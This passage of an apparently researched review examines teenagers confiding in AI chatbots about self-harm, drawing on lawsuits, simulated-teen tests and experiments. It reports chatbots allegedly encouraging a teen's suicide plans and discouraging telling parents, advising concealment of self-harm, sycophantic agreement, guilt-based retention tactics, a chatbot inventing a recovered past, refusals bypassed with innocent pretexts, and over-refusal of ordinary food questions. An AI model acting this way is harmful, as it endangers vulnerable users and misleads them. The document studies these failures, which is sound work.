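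Users may also pick up the word "addiction" from one another. On the self-injury message boards that Whitlock and her co-authors studied, members described self-harm as an addiction and counted the days since their last episode. Teenagers on a forum about a chatbot may learn to describe their use in similar terms, whether or not the terms fit.

The alternative view is that heavy use makes up for something missing. If so, people with less support should use chatbots more, and their use should fall when they find support elsewhere. There is some evidence for both. In the survey by the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, young people were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health if their caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or if they didn't know professional help was possible. Bullied teenagers were more likely to be heavy users. Some of the Character.AI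 users lost interest once they had friends or a partner, and one explained that having a boyfriend had made the romantic role-play pointless. But this comes from only 18 posts, and making friends may be a sign that a teenager was already feeling better.

Compensation must also include people who have someone to turn to. Most of the adults in the study by Varadarajan and colleagues had professional care, and more than half didn't say they lacked a person they trusted. These adults had support, but the consequences of using it felt too serious. A teenager with a loving mother may be in the same position if she thinks the truth would break her mother's heart.

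Compensation also doesn't explain why some teenagers kept using an app they believed was making them lonelier. The two accounts may describe different points in the same process. A lonely teenager starts using a chatbot for company, sees less of their friends, becomes lonelier and needs the chatbot more. Limiting their time on the app might break the habit, but unless someone also helps with the loneliness, they still have a good reason to go back.

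Compensation seems to explain better than addiction who starts confiding in AI and why they return when they feel low. Addiction partly describes the loss of control that a smaller number report, though no study has shown how many teenagers reach that point.

Few researchers have followed the same teenagers over time to see whether loneliness leads them to rely on AI, relying on AI makes them lonelier, or both. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest that young people with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its census, but with new children each time. It will therefore show how AI use changes from year to year, but not whether a lonely 13-year-old who starts confiding in a chatbot is more or less lonely at 14.

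## What AI says to distressed teenagers: case records and simulated conversations

Surveys and Reddit posts show why teenagers confide in chatbots but include little of what the chatbots replied. Evidence about the replies comes mostly from company figures, conversations families have submitted in court, and tests in which adults pose as distressed teenagers.

### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations

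OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to a company figure cited in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week.

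The estimate covers users of all ages, so it can't show how many were teenagers. It also leaves out young people who talk about self-harm but don't want to die.

Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,500 in every million users show real signs of suicidal intent. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag about 1,350 people correctly and 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms, and warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. OpenAI's figure is now more than a year old.

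OpenAI published test results for an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that 91% of the new model's replies followed OpenAI's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in everyday use. But the company also wrote the guidelines and ran the test. Even experts often differ on what a good reply is. Clinicians who rated replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

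### What families and states allege in court

In autumn 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI. According to a 2024 Futurism report, her son had developed an intense relationship with one of the app's characters.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide that April at 16. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn users of the dangers. A press release from their lawyers, Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT validated and encouraged Adam's plans and gave him practical information. The parents also allege that it dissuaded him from telling them about his thoughts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*. They argue that OpenAI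 could have prevented this, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes their claim that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, such as content blocking and users' access to emergency services. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the case with similar ones so that a single court could handle them. The group included 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) and 12 according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The judge put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. In October, Tech Justice Law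 (2026) announced three further suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

States have also begun to sue OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with eight separate suits. Bernard and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that these states coordinated, share lawyers and used long identical passages. The eight complaints are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent findings.

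The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT too agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They are seeking penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. One of Arizona's allegations resembles the Raines'. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the state's claim that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities.

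OpenAI replied that it already has protections for younger users, including parental controls and break reminders. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for things like learning and productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. That average is not very reassuring, because a few teenagers could still be using ChatGPT heavily. If 29 teenagers used it for five minutes each and one used it for four hours, the average would be under 13 minutes.

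A complaint gives one side's account, and the other side may quote different parts of the same conversation. A lawsuit can still produce evidence that researchers can't get, because a court can order a company to hand over chat logs, internal tests and emails, which can show what the chatbot said and what the company knew.

The cause of a death is harder to establish. A court may decide that a chatbot probably contributed to one teenager's death, but that wouldn't show how often such conversations end in harm. Families sue because something terrible has happened, so court records leave out teenagers who had similar conversations and came to no harm, or who got help. The state suits focus largely on a separate question, whether OpenAI misled consumers.

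Many lawsuits also end before a court decides whether the product caused the harm, though a settlement can still lead to changes in the product. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Levy reports that Meta will add stronger safety measures for children.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

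In a simulated-user test, researchers know exactly what they told the chatbot and can tell many chatbots the same thing. Three such tests from 2025 were fairly large. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT, and Altiorem's *Fake friend* summarizes the results. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a test of 25 popular chatbots by a team led by the paediatrician Ryan Brewster. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran by far the largest test.

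| Test | Simulated users | Replies collected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Three 13-year-olds, one each for self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse | 60 prompts, each sent 20 times | 638 of 1,200 replies harmful (53%) |
| Brewster's team | Three teenagers, needing help with self-harm, sexual assault or substance use | 75 conversations with 25 chatbots | General-purpose assistants failed to refer the user to suitable help in about 25% of conversations |
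| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Children, teenagers, adults and elderly people in 2,160 scenarios | 8,640 conversations with four models | About 37% of rated replies made further harm more likely |

These results are out of date because companies have replaced most of the models involved. Researchers have since tested ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for younger users.

The 53% could mean that about half of the prompts always drew a harmful reply, or that every prompt drew one about half the time. The second would be worse for a persistent teenager, because someone who sent the same prompt three times would have about a seven in eight chance of getting at least one harmful reply. The 1,200 replies came through the API, which developers use to build a company's models into their own products, so they may not have passed through all the safeguards in the ChatGPT app.

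The campaign group's researchers also tested the app, signing up as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT checked neither their age nor whether a parent had agreed. Their conversations lasted up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused a request, they could often get an answer by giving an innocent reason for asking.

Brewster's team used scenarios written to train health care workers. Companion apps did worse than general-purpose assistants on all five measures, including empathy and recognizing when a person should take over. The team didn't test clinicians on the same scenarios, so Brewster cautioned against general statements about quality. Each of the 25 chatbots faced each of the three scenarios only once, for a total of 75 conversations, and a second attempt might have gone differently.

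### How the replies went wrong

Giving out harmful practical information is the easiest failure to measure. The self-harm persona got harmful information from ChatGPT within two minutes, and material about suicide in a little over an hour. Prompts about eating disorders drew the highest share of harmful replies, at 66%. On a forum, someone has to know the answer and be willing to give it, and a moderator may delete it. A chatbot can tailor the answer to the person asking, and may offer more than they asked for. Of the harmful replies, 47% included personalized suggestions for continuing the conversation.

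**Normalization.** In 2024, Futurism found dozens of user-made characters about self-harm on Character.AI. A search from an account with its age set to 14 easily found them, and together they had hundreds of thousands of chats. Some claimed expertise in supporting people who self-harm. One character's profile said it self-harmed, and when the reporters said they did too, its replies presented this as a bond between them. It also gave advice on concealment. Character.AI's terms banned content that glorified self-harm. The company did not reply before publication.

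Some of these characters offered the shared experience that draws people to self-harm communities, but the experience was invented. A forum member who has self-harmed may get better and come back to help others, but nothing in a profile built around self-harm would lead the character to recover.

Many of the characters mixed self-harm with romance. Jill Emanuele, a psychologist who read the conversations, worried they would teach a teenager that self-harm earns care from the character. This resembles what researchers found on Instagram, where pictures of more severe injuries drew more comments. The journalists were looking for bad examples, though, so their report can't show how many teenagers came across these characters or what happened to those who did.

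**Co-rumination** means going over problems together repeatedly in a way that deepens distress. A single reply can hardly show it, but it can show the habit of agreeing that makes it likely. In the second study covered by Science News, Harini Suresh and colleagues at Brown University used old transcripts of real people's chats with chatbots to hold new conversations with models told to use a common therapy technique. Licensed psychologists found replies that reinforced a client's unhealthy ideas about their father, and others that made a lonely client feel more rejected. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, both long out of date.

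A friend who hears the same grievance for the tenth time may get bored or suggest going out, but a chatbot can continue for as long as the user wants. None of these tests measured whether the user's distress grew, so they can't show how often agreement turns into co-rumination.

A **missed interruption** is a reply that contains nothing dangerous but leaves out what would have helped, such as asking whether the person is safe. The missing referrals in Brewster's test are one example. Futurism found another when reporters told a character outright that they could not stop harming themselves, and the platform showed neither a warning nor a helpline.

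Teenagers who say outright that they are in crisis should be the easiest to recognize. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 2,046 messages about mental health crises in which models had particular trouble with indirect or ambiguous signs of risk. Someone who avoids asking for help directly, as people on suicide discussion boards often did, may get a pleasant reply that addresses only their literal words.

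### Agreement, sympathy and refusal

Two studies from 2026 tested how models respond to people with eating disorders. These people often ask for help with the disordered behavior itself, such as advice on eating less. An assistant can harm them by complying, but it can also let them down by refusing to talk about food.

Suppose a 15-year-old writes that she had lunch with friends and now feels disgusting and out of control. An AI can endorse her belief by agreeing that she lost control. It can validate only the feeling by saying that the guilt sounds horrible, without agreeing that lunch was a mistake. Or it can refuse to discuss eating and give her a helpline number. Validating the feeling is the safest start, but she still needs someone to question the idea that eating lunch was a failure.

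In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) used 11,712 prompts to measure how often three small models refused completely. Each prompt combined a context with a request. A context was risky if the user mentioned an eating disorder or gave a misleading reason for asking, such as a doctor's approval, and a request was risky if any direct answer might be unsafe.

| Context | Request | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
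|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| Risky | Neutral | 45.9% | 46.5% | 94.4% |
| Risky | Risky | 69.5% | 96.6% | 82.9% |

The models' responses depended much more on the context than on the request. Gemma refused almost none of the risky requests when the user gave no sign of a disorder, but nearly all of the ordinary ones when the context was risky. A person who hid an eating disorder could therefore get dangerous advice, while someone who disclosed one could be refused an answer about an everyday food.

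A clinician on the research team reviewed 268 of the replies and judged only 44.7% safe. Every complete refusal counted as safe, but some replies opened with a warning and then gave the advice anyway. A reader or a crude automated test might mistake these replies for cautious ones.

The clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted nevertheless cautioned that refusal is not enough and that a reply should balance safety with empathy. The safety ratings assess the text of a refusal, not what the person does next. A teenager who has just admitted to an eating disorder for the first time might take a refusal as proof that she should have kept quiet. She might also ask again without mentioning the disorder, which the table suggests would often work.

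Wang, Chu and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, newer models that are all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They took 97 real questions from an online eating disorder community and sent each one alone and with each of 16 short user profiles. The profiles varied the person's race, gender and body size, and most also mentioned an eating disorder.

Another AI model rated each reply as low, medium or high risk in seven categories, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or reinforcing negative beliefs about oneself. A low-risk reply had to engage with the question while avoiding the harm. The researchers counted flat refusals separately, reasoning that refusing to answer ordinary questions about food or exercise can treat normal concerns as illness and deny people useful guidance.

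These models refused in only 0.04% of replies, so they were not overly cautious. With a profile attached, GLM scored 82.8% for safety, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. Without one, scores were six to eight points lower and high-risk replies were about twice as common. The users' language contained clues that they were vulnerable, but the models often failed to act on those clues.

The scores can also make a reply look safer than it is. In each of seven categories, a reply gets two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high, and its score is the percentage it earns of the 14 possible points. A reply with dangerous advice in one category and low risk in the other six would score 86%, better than GLM's average. The AI judge was also somewhat lenient. In a sample that a clinician also rated, the judge rated the risk lower than the clinician did 18% of the time and higher 7% of the time.

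When a profile mentioned an eating disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points overall but fell in one category, which covered narrow or stereotyped views of eating disorders. The models were more careful about advice but often did not correct the user's misconceptions, for instance about who develops an eating disorder or which experiences count as a real illness. Sympathetic replies on some self-harm message boards similarly left misconceptions uncorrected.

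The models' replies were also safer for some users than others. For the same question, scores were about 15 points higher for GLM and Gemma, and 25 points higher for Qwen, when the profile gave a low body mass index instead of a high one. Female profiles got slightly safer replies than male ones, and White profiles got slightly safer replies than Black or Asian ones. The pattern fits the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin, White women. If replies about self-harm follow a similar pattern, boys may get less safe ones, but the study did not test this.

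Eating disorders are only partly comparable to self-harm. Everyone has to eat, so a model needs to answer many questions about food, and it is hard to tell which ones come from someone who is ill. Self-harm has no harmless everyday version, so a model can safely refuse to give information about methods every time, provided it continues to talk to the person.

### Whether long conversations are worse

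A long conversation can be riskier for two reasons. First, it contains more replies. If each reply had a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one that did. Second, the model may become more likely to give such a reply as the conversation goes on.

There is some evidence for the second. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model stayed safe more consistently over long conversations about self-harm and suicide, which implies that the earlier model had become less safe as conversations went on. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. That is higher than the 91% in the main test, but the two tests used different conversations, so this doesn't show that length makes ChatGPT safer.

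In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of ChatGPT, the most serious material about suicide appeared after more than an hour. But the researchers were asking for different things by then, so the delay doesn't show that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened. Researchers could test this better by sending the same message at the start of one conversation and at the end of another.

To study how harm builds up, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues began with 18 reported cases in which AI had contributed to serious harm, three for each of six conditions, including depression, anorexia and suicide. An AI model turned these into scenarios about people of different ages, genders and incomes. The simulated user then went through the stages of a clinical model of the condition, from early signs to crisis, in conversations that averaged about 18 exchanges. In certain high-risk scenarios, some models made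 things worse in more than 70% of their replies.

Two features of the design limit what the simulations can show. The scenarios called for the user to deteriorate, so a good reply had little chance to change the course of the conversation. An AI model rated each reply without the conversation before it, so it could detect an openly harmful reply but not harm that built up through many replies that each looked acceptable, as it would in co-rumination.

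Wang, Chu and colleagues tried longer conversations in a pilot but dropped them because the simulated users drifted from the original question, which made it hard to tell what had changed the replies. The main study therefore covers only the first reply. The researchers think this limit may make the models look safer than they are in real use.

### How well scripted teenagers stand in for real ones

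Simulated-user tests are good at showing that a failure can happen but much worse at showing how often it does, because researchers choose what to ask and may press on after a refusal. Harm connected to the AI appeared in 10.5% of the donated adult conversations from Character.AI and Replika, far below the 53% in the campaign group's test. The two studies defined harm differently, but one would expect a gap anyway, since the campaign group's testers were looking for failures and the adults were mostly just talking.

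Scripts can also make chatbots look better than they are. Training scenarios for health care workers describe a problem that a good listener should recognize, but a real teenager might mention it as a joke, or only after two weeks of talking about homework. A new test account lacks the months of earlier conversations that some chatbots draw on.

More realistic tests are harder to interpret. Wang, Chu and colleagues used real questions, but people had written them for others with eating disorders and might have worded them differently for a chatbot. Pucci and colleagues wrote their own prompts to change one feature at a time, and they left out the user's age. The Brown team used real people's words, but those people had been answering a different chatbot, so their next message stayed the same even if the new model said something kinder.

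Expert ratings can mislead too, because an expert may approve of a message that makes a real 15-year-old close the app, or dislike a clumsy one that gets her to wake her sister for help. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies how people interact with AI, told Science News that researchers still need to find out whether the average teenager is at risk or these upsetting examples are extreme exceptions.

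## How a chatbot's style affects teenagers: experiments

Tests with simulated users show what a chatbot writes, but only experiments with real people can show how its style affects them. Researchers have varied how warm, agreeable or human-like a chatbot is, then measured outcomes such as trust, attachment and loneliness. Most of these experiments studied adults, but one studied young adolescents.

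### Two replies to a bad day at school

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two short conversations between a student and a chatbot to 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. In both conversations, classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to them about it.

The "relational" chatbot wrote in the first person, said it hated what had happened and promised it was "always here to listen". The "transparent" chatbot was kind but more formal. It mentioned that AI has no feelings and described what many students feel and what research shows. The conversations were almost the same length, and the researchers randomized their order.

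| Adolescents' average rating (1 to 5) | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |

The biggest gap was in emotional closeness. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful is doubtful. They drew it because the difference in helpfulness was not significant in their adjusted analysis. But that difference (0.41 points) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which they counted as significant, and it would be significant in a simple comparison of the two averages. The trust result is also less certain than the others, since the researchers don't list it among the effects that held up in further checks.

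Of the adolescents who chose a style or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. Among parents, the figures were 53.4% and 28.8%. The share of adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot falls to about 60% if we include the 27 who didn't want to chat with either and the four who weren't sure.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that warmth especially attracts vulnerable adolescents. But on the anxiety scale, where the average is 50, the relational group scored 51.3 and the transparent group 44.9. The relational group was therefore about as anxious as most people their age, while the 35 or so adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot were less anxious than average.

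Boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did on all five measures. Researchers should study this difference further, because the interviews about self-harm communities include almost no boys.

The adolescents in the experiment read about someone else's everyday problem and rated the replies straight away, without using a chatbot themselves. Few teenagers would be ashamed of being ignored in a group project, so their preferences might be different if they were talking about self-harm. Some might want more warmth, and others might find it easier to confide in something that was obviously not a person. The conversations also differed in several ways, including praise, promises and the statement about feelings, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

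### When the chatbot takes the user's side

A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with or flatters users when it should not. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For a set of messages describing potentially harmful actions, including self-harm, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

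The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They also trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants apologized or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic ones.

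When a teenager who self-harms has a dispute with someone, that person may be the one best placed to help. A girl who has just argued with her mother may feel better if a chatbot says her mother was unfair, but she may then be less willing to talk to her mother.

The experiments dealt with less serious situations. They measured what adults intended to do after a single conversation, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same name that they chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people's reactions to a chatbot that told them they had behaved badly.

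One of the experiments also varied tone. A friendly, human-like style made no detectable difference to how right people felt they were or whether they wanted to make up with the other person. This suggests designers could make a chatbot less sycophantic while keeping it friendly. It also means that a formal tone would not protect a teenager from a chatbot that agrees when it shouldn't.

### What weeks of conversation do

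*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative trial of warmth and attachment. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking model joked, expressed emotion, claimed its own experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal, emotional topics or UK politics.

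| Outcome (0 to 100) | Effect of a relationship-seeking style | Effect of emotional topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

People who talked to relationship-seeking versions were also 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. These versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session.

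Conversations with the warmer versions improved people's mood a little more at the time, but after a month they made no detectable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People assigned to discuss emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version of the chatbot, not the warmest. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

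Kirk and colleagues also looked for people whose ratings showed that they wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. They regard this pattern as an early sign of dependence, though it is not a diagnosis. About 23% of people fitted it. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more would develop the pattern. This rose to one more for every 11 when comparing people who had both a relationship-seeking version and emotional topics with those who had neither.

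In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and spending less time with other people, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers randomized the topic and whether people used text or voice, not how long they talked, so the same selection problem applies: people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk for longer.

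The trial also gives some evidence against a simple link between warmth and dependence. After adjusting for time spent, people whose chatbot had an emotionally expressive voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed (by 0.11 on a five-point scale). But they also used the chatbot for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4. If an appealing voice increases dependence by getting people to talk more, adjusting for time would hide that effect.

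Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that made this comparison by assigning 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day. It found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

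That trial gives some reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive, but commercial apps may put more pressure on users to stay. The same paper describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, when users said goodbye. These tactics made users stay longer.

### Students who texted each other

According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), its researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam or write one sentence in a journal. Texting Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did, but only students who texted each other became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for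 Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' messages, so a lack of empathy can't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that students also needed to give support. The students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards one another. Li's suggestion fits what members of self-harm communities say about feeling useful when they help others.

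The experiment didn't test that explanation directly, and there are others. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that a third exchanged contact details afterwards. They may have felt less lonely because they had met a possible friend. Most participants also weren't very lonely to begin with, and texting a fellow student about college is quite different from confiding in someone who also self-harms.

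These students were the participants closest in age to teenagers in the weeks-long trials. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, found that research on mood and consumer AI has mostly studied adults and that longitudinal evidence on adolescents is especially limited. It describes one study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. That supports selection more than influence, though the study wasn't an experiment.

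### Chatbots built to treat people

The trials so far mostly tested chatbots as companions. Chatbots designed for therapy have had better results. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some received Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list.

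Therabot reduced symptoms of all three problems more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Landes reports in *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study* that depression symptoms fell by up to 51%. Therabot may not have caused all of that fall, since some people improve while they wait. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that users trusted Therabot and could communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional.

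This trial is the best evidence here that a chatbot's support can help people with serious problems. It also complicates the case against warm chatbots, because its users felt a strong connection to the chatbot and got better. But because the trial compared them with people on a waiting list, we can't tell whether they improved because of the therapy techniques, the connection or having something to do each day. The trial also excluded everyone under 18 and did not set out to treat self-harm.

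Evidence from younger people is positive but less specific. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of studies with adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced distress overall. Retrieval chatbots, which choose from existing replies, were the most reliable. Generative chatbots, which write a new reply each time, had more variable results. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies of chatbots that teach people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Depression consistently improved in the short term, while results for anxiety were mixed.

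ChatGPT or a companion app may not have the same effect on a teenager. Kirk and colleagues tested ordinary emotional conversations with a general-purpose model and found no benefit after a month.

### A chatbot that claims to have recovered

Many people join self-harm communities to meet others who have been through the same thing. In *Collective Voice*, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could imitate such a peer for people with eating disorders. Their chatbot, RecoveryTeller, presented itself as someone who had recovered. It described a struggle from its invented past, then suggested a way to cope. A second chatbot, WellnessBot, gave similar advice without claiming such experience.

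Twenty-six women aged 18 to 39 used each chatbot for ten days, in random order. They then compared the two.

| Which chatbot was better for | RecoveryTeller | WellnessBot | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Willingness to communicate | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Information | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Overall preference | 9 | 13 | 4 |

RecoveryTeller's invented past produced a much stronger bond but little more trust, and more women preferred WellnessBot overall. Some said that RecoveryTeller gave them hope or made a relapse feel like part of getting better. One had seen so many people relapse in online communities that she feared she would too, and the chatbot's story reassured her.

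The problem with this reassurance is that nobody had recovered. Choi and colleagues had no checked collection of recovery stories for the chatbot to use, so it made them up. The researchers told participants that the experiences were simulated, but many still believed the stories drew on real people's lives. When one woman said she often felt she wanted to die and asked if RecoveryTeller had felt the same, it said that it had and offered to tell her how it had coped. Unlike the same words from a real person, the chatbot's reply was not evidence that someone can survive such feelings.

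The stories could also discourage people. One woman felt further from recovery when she compared herself with a character who had already recovered. Others lost trust because the stories were vague, and one wanted more explicit accounts of the illness. RecoveryTeller had instructions to leave out details that might trigger disordered eating, such as numbers and body measurements. Specific details make an experience believable, but some are dangerous to share, so a safe version of this chatbot may always be a bit unconvincing.

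Two researchers read the conversations every day and saw no replies that encouraged self-harm. A company with millions of users could not supervise its chatbot so closely. The study shows that a chatbot can imitate the feeling of shared experience, but it didn't measure whether anyone's eating disorder improved.

A more honest chatbot would pass on real accounts from people who had recovered and agreed to share them, and would say clearly that these are other people's experiences. Some teenagers would probably find this less comforting than being told "I've been there too".

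### Warmth or distance

The features that make it easier to confide in a chatbot can also make people attached to it. A chatbot that says "I'm always here for you" reassures a frightened teenager that she won't get into trouble for talking. It also presents itself as constantly available, which no parent or friend can be.

**The case for warmth** is that many teenagers otherwise tell no one about their distress. They may leave a chatbot that sounds impersonal after one message, and anxious teenagers seem the least likely to prefer that style. Those who leave might stop talking about their distress or move to a companion app with weaker safeguards. Therabot's users also show that people can feel close to a chatbot and benefit from it.

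**The case for a more distant style** is that warmth may do little to make people share more. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were already fairly comfortable sharing personal information, averaging 68 out of 100 across all versions. A relationship-seeking style raised this by only 2.5 points, but raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0. People also came to like the colder versions more over time. If teenagers respond as adults did, they would tell a plainer chatbot almost as much and find it easier to leave.

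Experiments with adults may not be a good guide to how teenagers respond. A 14-year-old who is hiding self-harm from her parents has more to fear from disclosure than an adult in a monitored study, so a chatbot's warmth might matter much more to her. She may also become attached more easily.

The choice is partly false, because "warmth" covers several different things. A chatbot can respond kindly to a teenager's feelings without claiming to have feelings itself, promising to be there forever or agreeing that her mother is to blame. Cheng and colleagues separated tone from agreement, but Kim and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues each changed many features at once. The most promising style is probably to treat the teenager kindly while being clear that the chatbot is a machine, but none of these experiments has tested this on teenagers who self-harm.

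### What a decisive trial would measure

A better trial would vary these features separately. Some teenagers would get a chatbot that responds warmly to their feelings, and others a more neutral one. Within each group, half would get a version that also talks as if it were a friend. All versions would give the same advice and the same crisis referrals, and none would be sycophantic. Another group would receive the usual support without a study chatbot.

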